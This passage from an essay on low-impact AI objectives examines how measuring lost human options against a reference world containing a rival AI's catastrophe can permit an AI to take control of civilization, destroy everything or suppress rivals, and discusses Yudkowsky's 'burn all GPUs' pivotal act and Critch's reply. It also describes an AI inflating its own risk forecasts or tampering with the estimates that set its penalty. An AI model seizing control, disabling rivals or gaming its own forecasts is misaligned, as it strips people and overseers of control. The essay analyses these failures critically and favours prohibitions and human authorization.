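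Their draft therefore has the two countries lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence worldwide. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ computing operations and monitor those above $10^{22}$. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, outside monitored facilities. The coalition would also track chips from the factory, inspect how their owners use them, and restrict research that could make dangerous systems possible with less computing.

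This agreement would let people keep using existing systems, so it would create something closer to the world in Anthropic's footnote, where AI stays near the level of a certain year, than to a world without any advanced AI. The expected index in that world might be above or below 130, depending on how much people gain from existing AI and how much it continues to displace their skills. Anyone who cites a possible agreement to criticize an AI should use that world's expected index and allow for the chance that negotiations fail. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their proposal doesn't yet exist.

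Companies have taken smaller steps. In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match it. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it was pacing its development and releases, with pauses in internal training and a model called GPT-6.1 Astra held back.

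Individual companies made these decisions and can reverse them, and the pledge that two of them share is about evaluators, not speed. So anyone forecasting the world without one company's AI should give some weight to the chance that its rivals would slow down, but can't yet assume they would stop.

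## What a catastrophe in the reference world permits or requires

If a company's rivals keep developing AI, the world without the company's AI may contain a catastrophe that that AI could prevent. An instruction to preserve people's options then means different things for the AI depending on whether the measure is one-sided and which AIs the reference world leaves out.

In the simplest case, a rival AI is certain to leave people with no options unless something stops it. The world without the instructed AI ends up at 0 on the options index from the earlier example, and the world without any advanced AI ends up at 130. Suppose the instructed AI has three choices. It can stand by, it can take control itself and leave people with few options, or it can stop the rival and leave people largely free. The table shows its penalty for each choice under three versions of the instruction.

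| What the AI does | Index | Two-sided, reference without this AI | One-sided, reference without this AI | One-sided, reference without any advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stands by | 0 | 0 | 0 | 130 |
| Takes control | 20 | 20 | 0 | 110 |
| Stops the rival, leaves people free | 100 | 100 | 0 | 30 |

Under the two-sided measure, the AI scores best by letting the catastrophe happen, and even taking control scores better than a proper rescue. Under the one-sided measure with the same reference world, none of these three actions is penalized. If the reference world also leaves out the rival, letting the catastrophe happen scores worst.

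### An asteroid that the AI must not deflect

Armstrong and Levinstein saw the problem with two-sided measures, so they split the job of aiming a laser at an asteroid between two AIs, Alice and Bob. A single low-impact AI wouldn't help, because the asteroid hits Earth in the world where the AI never starts, and an undamaged Earth differs enormously from that world.

That workaround fails once the two AIs can notice each other, as they probably could if their job were to stop a rival AI. Armstrong and Levinstein considered having each AI learn a general idea of low impact from the worlds where its partner is off, then apply it when the partner is on. But an AI could just as well learn the rule "nothing happens if my partner is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on", which fits all those worlds too. The rule looks contrived to a person, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to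 exclude such rules in general.

Exempting the rescue from the penalty is also difficult. Arbital considers a low-impact AI that carries out one part of a plan to save many galaxies from a hostile AI. Saving them is the purpose of the plan, but it is also a vast effect. If the rescue counts toward the penalty, the AI might do its part in the way least likely to work, or act afterward to restore the danger to its previous level.

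A reference world in ruins can give the AI a reason to cause the same ruin. Suppose news of the AI frightens governments into shutting down the rival that would have destroyed everything. People then keep all their options but have none in the reference world, so a two-sided measure gives the AI a penalty of 130. The AI could remove the penalty by destroying everything. The earlier dilemma about replacing an AI that fails to start has the same cause.

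### How the permission grows

A one-sided measure never rewards destruction but may permit it, as Turner noticed about his non-obstruction condition. If people are doomed with the AI off, because a hostile AI will come along soon afterward, then an AI that kills them first is "not obstructive". He also gave the reverse case, in which switching on a friendly AI sets off a nuclear bomb through a long chain of accidents, so the AI counts as obstructive. He attributed both results to the fact that his condition describes what actually happens, whatever the AI intends. Good intentions are less of a safeguard when the condition is part of the AI's instructions, because an AI that sincerely tries to follow them would still be permitted to kill people who are doomed without it.

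Most forecasters would give a probability of doom instead of treating it as certain. Let $p$ be the probability of a catastrophe in the world without this AI. If people reach 130 without a catastrophe and 0 with one, the expected index in that world is

$$130(1-p) + 0 \cdot p = 130(1-p)$$

This is the bar the AI has to clear. Every extra percentage point of risk lowers it by 1.3 points.

| Probability of catastrophe | Bar |
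| --- | --- |
| 0 | 130 |
| 0.1 | 117 |
| 0.4 | 78 |
| 0.7 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 13 |

An AI that takes control and leaves people with 20 fails this test when the probability of a catastrophe in the reference world is 0.4, but passes when that probability exceeds about 0.85. The AI acts the same way in both cases, so the result changes only because the forecast about somebody else does.

Comparing possible futures by position, from worst to best, captures some of this. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.9 and the AI leaves people with 13 for certain, the averages are equal, but the comparison by position shows a loss of 11.7 because the AI has removed the one future in ten in which people would have reached 130. But the comparison can never show a loss larger than the bar. At a probability of 0.9, an AI that ends everything receives a penalty of 13, compared with 130 if there were no danger.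 If a reckless shortcut gained it 15 extra points on its task, it would take the shortcut.

The catastrophe may also be one that humanity survives. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if companies soon build AIs that can develop technology without human help, people will probably survive but never regain power. Superintelligent AIs with even a slight concern for humanity could keep it alive and comfortable while keeping nearly all the resources of the reachable universe for themselves. A commenter replied that this balance is fragile, since slightly less concern would lead to extinction and slightly more to real power sharing.

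If people in such a future had an index of 30, the bar would be $130 - 100p$, or 40 at a probability of 0.9. This is higher than 13, but as the probability approaches 1, the bar approaches 30, the index of the future that the instruction is supposed to prevent. An AI could take permanent control of civilization, keep everyone comfortable and pass the test, because another AI would have done the same.

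### Who supplies the probability

Whoever chooses $p$ largely decides what the AI may do, and the AI itself may be the one choosing. In Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, the AI calculates its own penalty using its own probability estimates, and they ask what would happen if it modified the part of itself that produces those estimates. They are not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact should want its future versions to share that commitment. They would want designers to define the source of the estimates abstractly, because if the definition is just "the output of that box over there", the AI can tamper with the box.

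This matters more when the reference contains a catastrophe, because the bar then depends heavily on the estimated risk. If the true risk is 10 percent and the AI puts it at 70 percent, the bar drops from 117 to 39. The AI can overestimate the risk without lying. If designers train it on its reward minus its penalty, and its own forecasts determine the penalty, training will favor gloomy forecasts over accurate ones because they make more plans acceptable. Acting on the forecast also removes the best way to check it, since nobody can find out what the AI's rivals would have done once it has disabled them.

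People also disagree about the risk. A Lawfare review describes the confidence of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call disaster "horribly straightforward" in their book about superintelligence. Someone who shares their confidence would set $p$ close to 1, while someone who finds their argument weak might choose 0.1. The same instruction would then allow almost anything under one estimate and very little under the other.

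### People who would have died anyway

Taking something from people who were about to lose it still seems wrong, and philosophers have long struggled to explain why. Erik Carlson imagines that you punch him, and that if you hadn't, he would have suffered a worse injury from a baseball bat. On the counterfactual comparative account of harm, your punch benefits him. Philosophers call this the problem of pre-emption, because one harm prevents another.

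In a related case, a coach chokes a player whom he would otherwise have dismembered, so the worse alternative comes from the attacker himself. Comparing with the world without this AI handles this case well, because an AI that never runs can't carry out its own threats. But the comparison still excuses a punch if someone else would otherwise have hit the victim with a baseball bat, and an AI with dangerous rivals is in the same position as the person who throws that punch.

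The test in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* counts it as harm when a drone bombs refugees whom rebels were about to kill, but Richens and colleagues showed that the test can also condemn a rescue. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that another recent repair, proposed by Daniel Immerman, fails when someone performs several actions at once, as an AI running as thousands of copies does all the time. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2022), in *Plural harm*, argue that two later versions of Parfit's idea of blaming the whole group are fatally flawed, and they doubt that any version can solve the problem of pre-emption. The idea therefore may not help when two companies each point to the other's dangerous AI.

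A 2005 German law allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone was about to use to kill people. If hijackers are about to crash a plane into a building, the passengers probably have only minutes to live, so a one-sided measure of their options would show almost no loss from shooting the plane down. Without settling the theory of harm, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* that the law violated the right to life and human dignity insofar as it affected innocent people on board. In the court's view, dignity deserves the same protection however long a person has left to live.

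The court's position seems right for AI too, at least as a starting point. A threat to people from one AI doesn't give another AI a claim to whatever they have left. An instruction that treats their options as nearly worthless is therefore mistaken, even if the forecast behind it is accurate.

### When the AI has to stop its rivals

Leaving all advanced AI out of the reference removes the permission, because the bar stays at 130 whatever the rivals do. But any damage the rivals cause then counts as a shortfall, so the AI can reduce its penalty by preventing that damage. This is an inference from how the measure works, and neither Turner nor Armstrong and Levinstein discuss it. The case resembles that of the robot that hid the sandwich, except that the changes now come from other people's laboratories.

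In the table, stopping the rival and leaving people free has the lowest penalty, assuming it works. If this gentler plan has only a 10 percent chance of success and leaves people with nothing when it fails, its expected index is 10, while taking control gives 20 for certain. The AI would take control whenever the gentler plan's chance of success was below 20 percent, so it could end up taking over the world because it was trying to preserve people's options.

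Adding a test of causation doesn't reliably remove this pressure. The test in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* also covers omissions such as leaving no tip, so an AI that stands by can count as harming people if it had a better alternative and they end up below the default. The stepwise reference avoids this pressure because it never penalizes an AI for doing nothing. But the rival is still running in that reference, so the AI is again permitted to do anything less bad than what the rival would do.

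### Burning all the GPUs

Some people think a powerful AI should stop its rivals, as Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin*. Computer hardware is everywhere and AI methods keep improving, so he expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the large developers hold back, this only delays the danger, unless hardware and software progress stops completely worldwide. Building a weak, safe AI doesn't help either, because it won't prevent someone else from building a dangerous one six months later.

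He concludes that whoever first controls such an AI must use it for a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and offers it as a slight overestimate of the power required. He argues that no weak act would be enough, so the AI would have to be capable of killing everyone. It would be safe only as long as its design worked, like the core of a nuclear reactor. It also couldn't practice, since people would notice a failed attempt to burn all the GPUs.

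He thinks doom is nearly certain, so his standard for success is low. He would accept an AI that completed such a task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. This is hard to dispute if the alternative is that everyone dies. Suppose a drastic intervention leaves people with an index of 100 half the time and 0 otherwise. Its expected index is 50, which beats waiting if the risk of catastrophe is above about 62 percent. Refusing to intervene lowers the expected index by 37 points if the risk is 90 percent, while intervening lowers it by 67 points if the risk is 10 percent.

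The AI researcher Andrew Critch, replying in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* and an earlier post, agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak act would be enough, but he thinks no single laboratory should plan a strong one. Other developers would fear that the laboratory might destroy the world by mistake, and would hurry to get ahead of it. The laboratory would also need employees willing to break property laws and violate national borders, whom its own managers would have reason to fear. Critch also thinks a laboratory that can demonstrate alarming capabilities doesn't have to act alone, since the evidence could persuade influential outsiders to support regulation.

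Rivals' fear of being attacked also affects the reference. If an AI's known readiness to disable its rivals makes them race harder, and this raises the risk of catastrophe from 40 to 60 percent, the bar falls from 78 to 52. The AI's own policy has then made its intervention easier to excuse, as when a company cites a race that it helped to start. A reference that branches off before the AI adopted the policy would avoid this problem.

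Critch would prefer that many institutions each contribute part of the same kind of change. His example is an "AI immune system" that combines a much more secure internet with a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Several states and companies would build and install it gradually. He claims that this is safer and more practical than a single drastic act, but not that humanity will manage it.

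Yudkowsky answered that the immune system sounds less frightening only because Critch left it vague. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. He also suggested that anyone who expects governments to cooperate on destroying dangerous hardware should first get them to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He thought that such a ban ought to be much simpler to get.

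Other participants doubted that a pivotal act would work as planned. One argued that intelligence doesn't remove the need to build things, and that even standard electronic components take 12 to 15 weeks to arrive. The participant also cited Stuxnet, a computer worm that probably destroyed only about 10 percent of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, even though its makers knew exactly what equipment they were attacking. A pivotal act has to stop every competitor, because any that remain will have even more reason to hurry.

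Yudkowsky seems right that effective worldwide enforcement would be drastic whoever ran it, but who runs it makes a large difference to people's options. If several governments share control of the devices, their citizens can still argue about the rules and change them, whereas an AI that has disabled all its rivals may leave nobody able to overrule it. Yudkowsky is also advising people what to build. Someone who accepts his argument could still object to an AI reaching the same conclusion alone, from a penalty formula and its own estimate of $p$.

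### What each remedy costs

Designers could raise the standard by limiting how far ahead the AI looks, guaranteeing people a minimum, or using the highest of several references. The table compares these remedies. It assumes that the yearly risk is constant over ten years and that people would have 130 throughout if nothing went wrong.

| Remedy | Bar at 40% risk | Bar at 90% risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
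| None | 78 | 13 |
| Time limit of one year | 124 | 103 |
| Guaranteed minimum of 60 | 78 | 60 |
| Highest of several references | 130 | 130 |

A time limit works because most of the danger lies beyond it. A 40 percent risk over ten years is only about 5 percent in the first year, and a 90 percent risk is about 21 percent. But the AI gets no credit for preventing anything after the limit. If people could avert a catastrophe in the third year by giving up 10 points now, a one-year measure would show only the loss of 10. The limit also stops working in an emergency, because a catastrophe a month away falls within it and the AI regains nearly all of its permission.

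A guaranteed minimum holds however bad the forecast gets, but the AI can still take a lot above it. Once the risk exceeds about 54 percent, an AI may lower people's index from 130 to 60. A strict minimum also doesn't help the AI choose when the danger is so severe that every option violates it. Suppose the best available plan cuts the risk from 90 to 60 percent. The expected index is then 52, so both this plan and standing by violate the minimum. If the minimum counts every shortfall, whoever causes it, the AI again has a reason to suppress its rivals. It seems safer to define the minimum as a limit on what the AI itself may take away.

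The AI could compare the actual world with several reference worlds: one without this AI, one without any advanced AI, and one where governments agreed to halt development. It would then measure lost options against whichever leaves people with the most, so a predicted catastrophe in one of them can't lower the standard. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a reason to expect the halted world to do well, because nearly all the other dangers humanity faces over the next thousand years are of its own making, and a civilization that could coordinate a lasting pause could probably deal with those too.

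But when rivals are dangerous, the AI can't meet this bar. At a risk of 40 percent, the AI from the earlier example is still 40 points short. Standing by would leave it 52 points short, so it is again under pressure to suppress its rivals. Anyone who wants the AI to intervene can also abuse the choice of worlds by adding a wonderful one.

Designers could forbid certain acts regardless of the forecast, instead of setting a higher threshold. These might include disabling other people's computers, seizing weapons and locking out the AI's operators. The German ruling is similar. It depends on whether innocent people are aboard the plane, but that is a present fact, which someone can often establish without predicting what would otherwise happen.

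Such a prohibition can leave people much worse off. Suppose a forbidden intervention would leave people with 40 points for certain. If the risk of catastrophe is 90 percent, obeying the prohibition loses them 27 points, because they can expect only 13 without the intervention. If the AI has raised a false alarm and the risk is only 10 percent, obeying saves them 77. Breaking the prohibition would leave people better off on average only if such alarms were right at least about three times in four. Nobody has a record of an AI's alarms about the end of the world from which to estimate this, so I think the prohibition is worth keeping despite the possible loss, even though some of the people it harms may be those the forbidden act would have saved. A list of prohibitions can also miss a harmful act that nobody thought of, or fail to stop the AI from persuading a person to do what the AI itself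 is forbidden to do.

Human authorization is more flexible. The AI would report the danger and propose a response, and people would decide what to do, using a risk estimate from evaluators with no stake in the answer. Those people also need the authority to decide. According to the German court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), the federal government had no power to make such a law. An AI company likewise has no authority to approve an attack on computers in another country, however accurate its estimate of the risk. Governments would have to decide on an act as drastic as burning GPUs.

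Getting authorization takes time, and the delay matters more when the danger is closer. If the risk is 40 percent over ten years, people lose about half a percentage point by waiting a month. If it is 90 percent within a single year, they lose about 23. Preparation would shorten the wait. Critch supports developing ways to shut down dangerous hardware in an emergency, as long as AI developers aren't the ones planning to build them, and governments could agree in advance on what evidence would justify using them. The evaluators would still need evidence that doesn't come from the AI, and they will have less of it if they have already handed most of the monitoring to AI.
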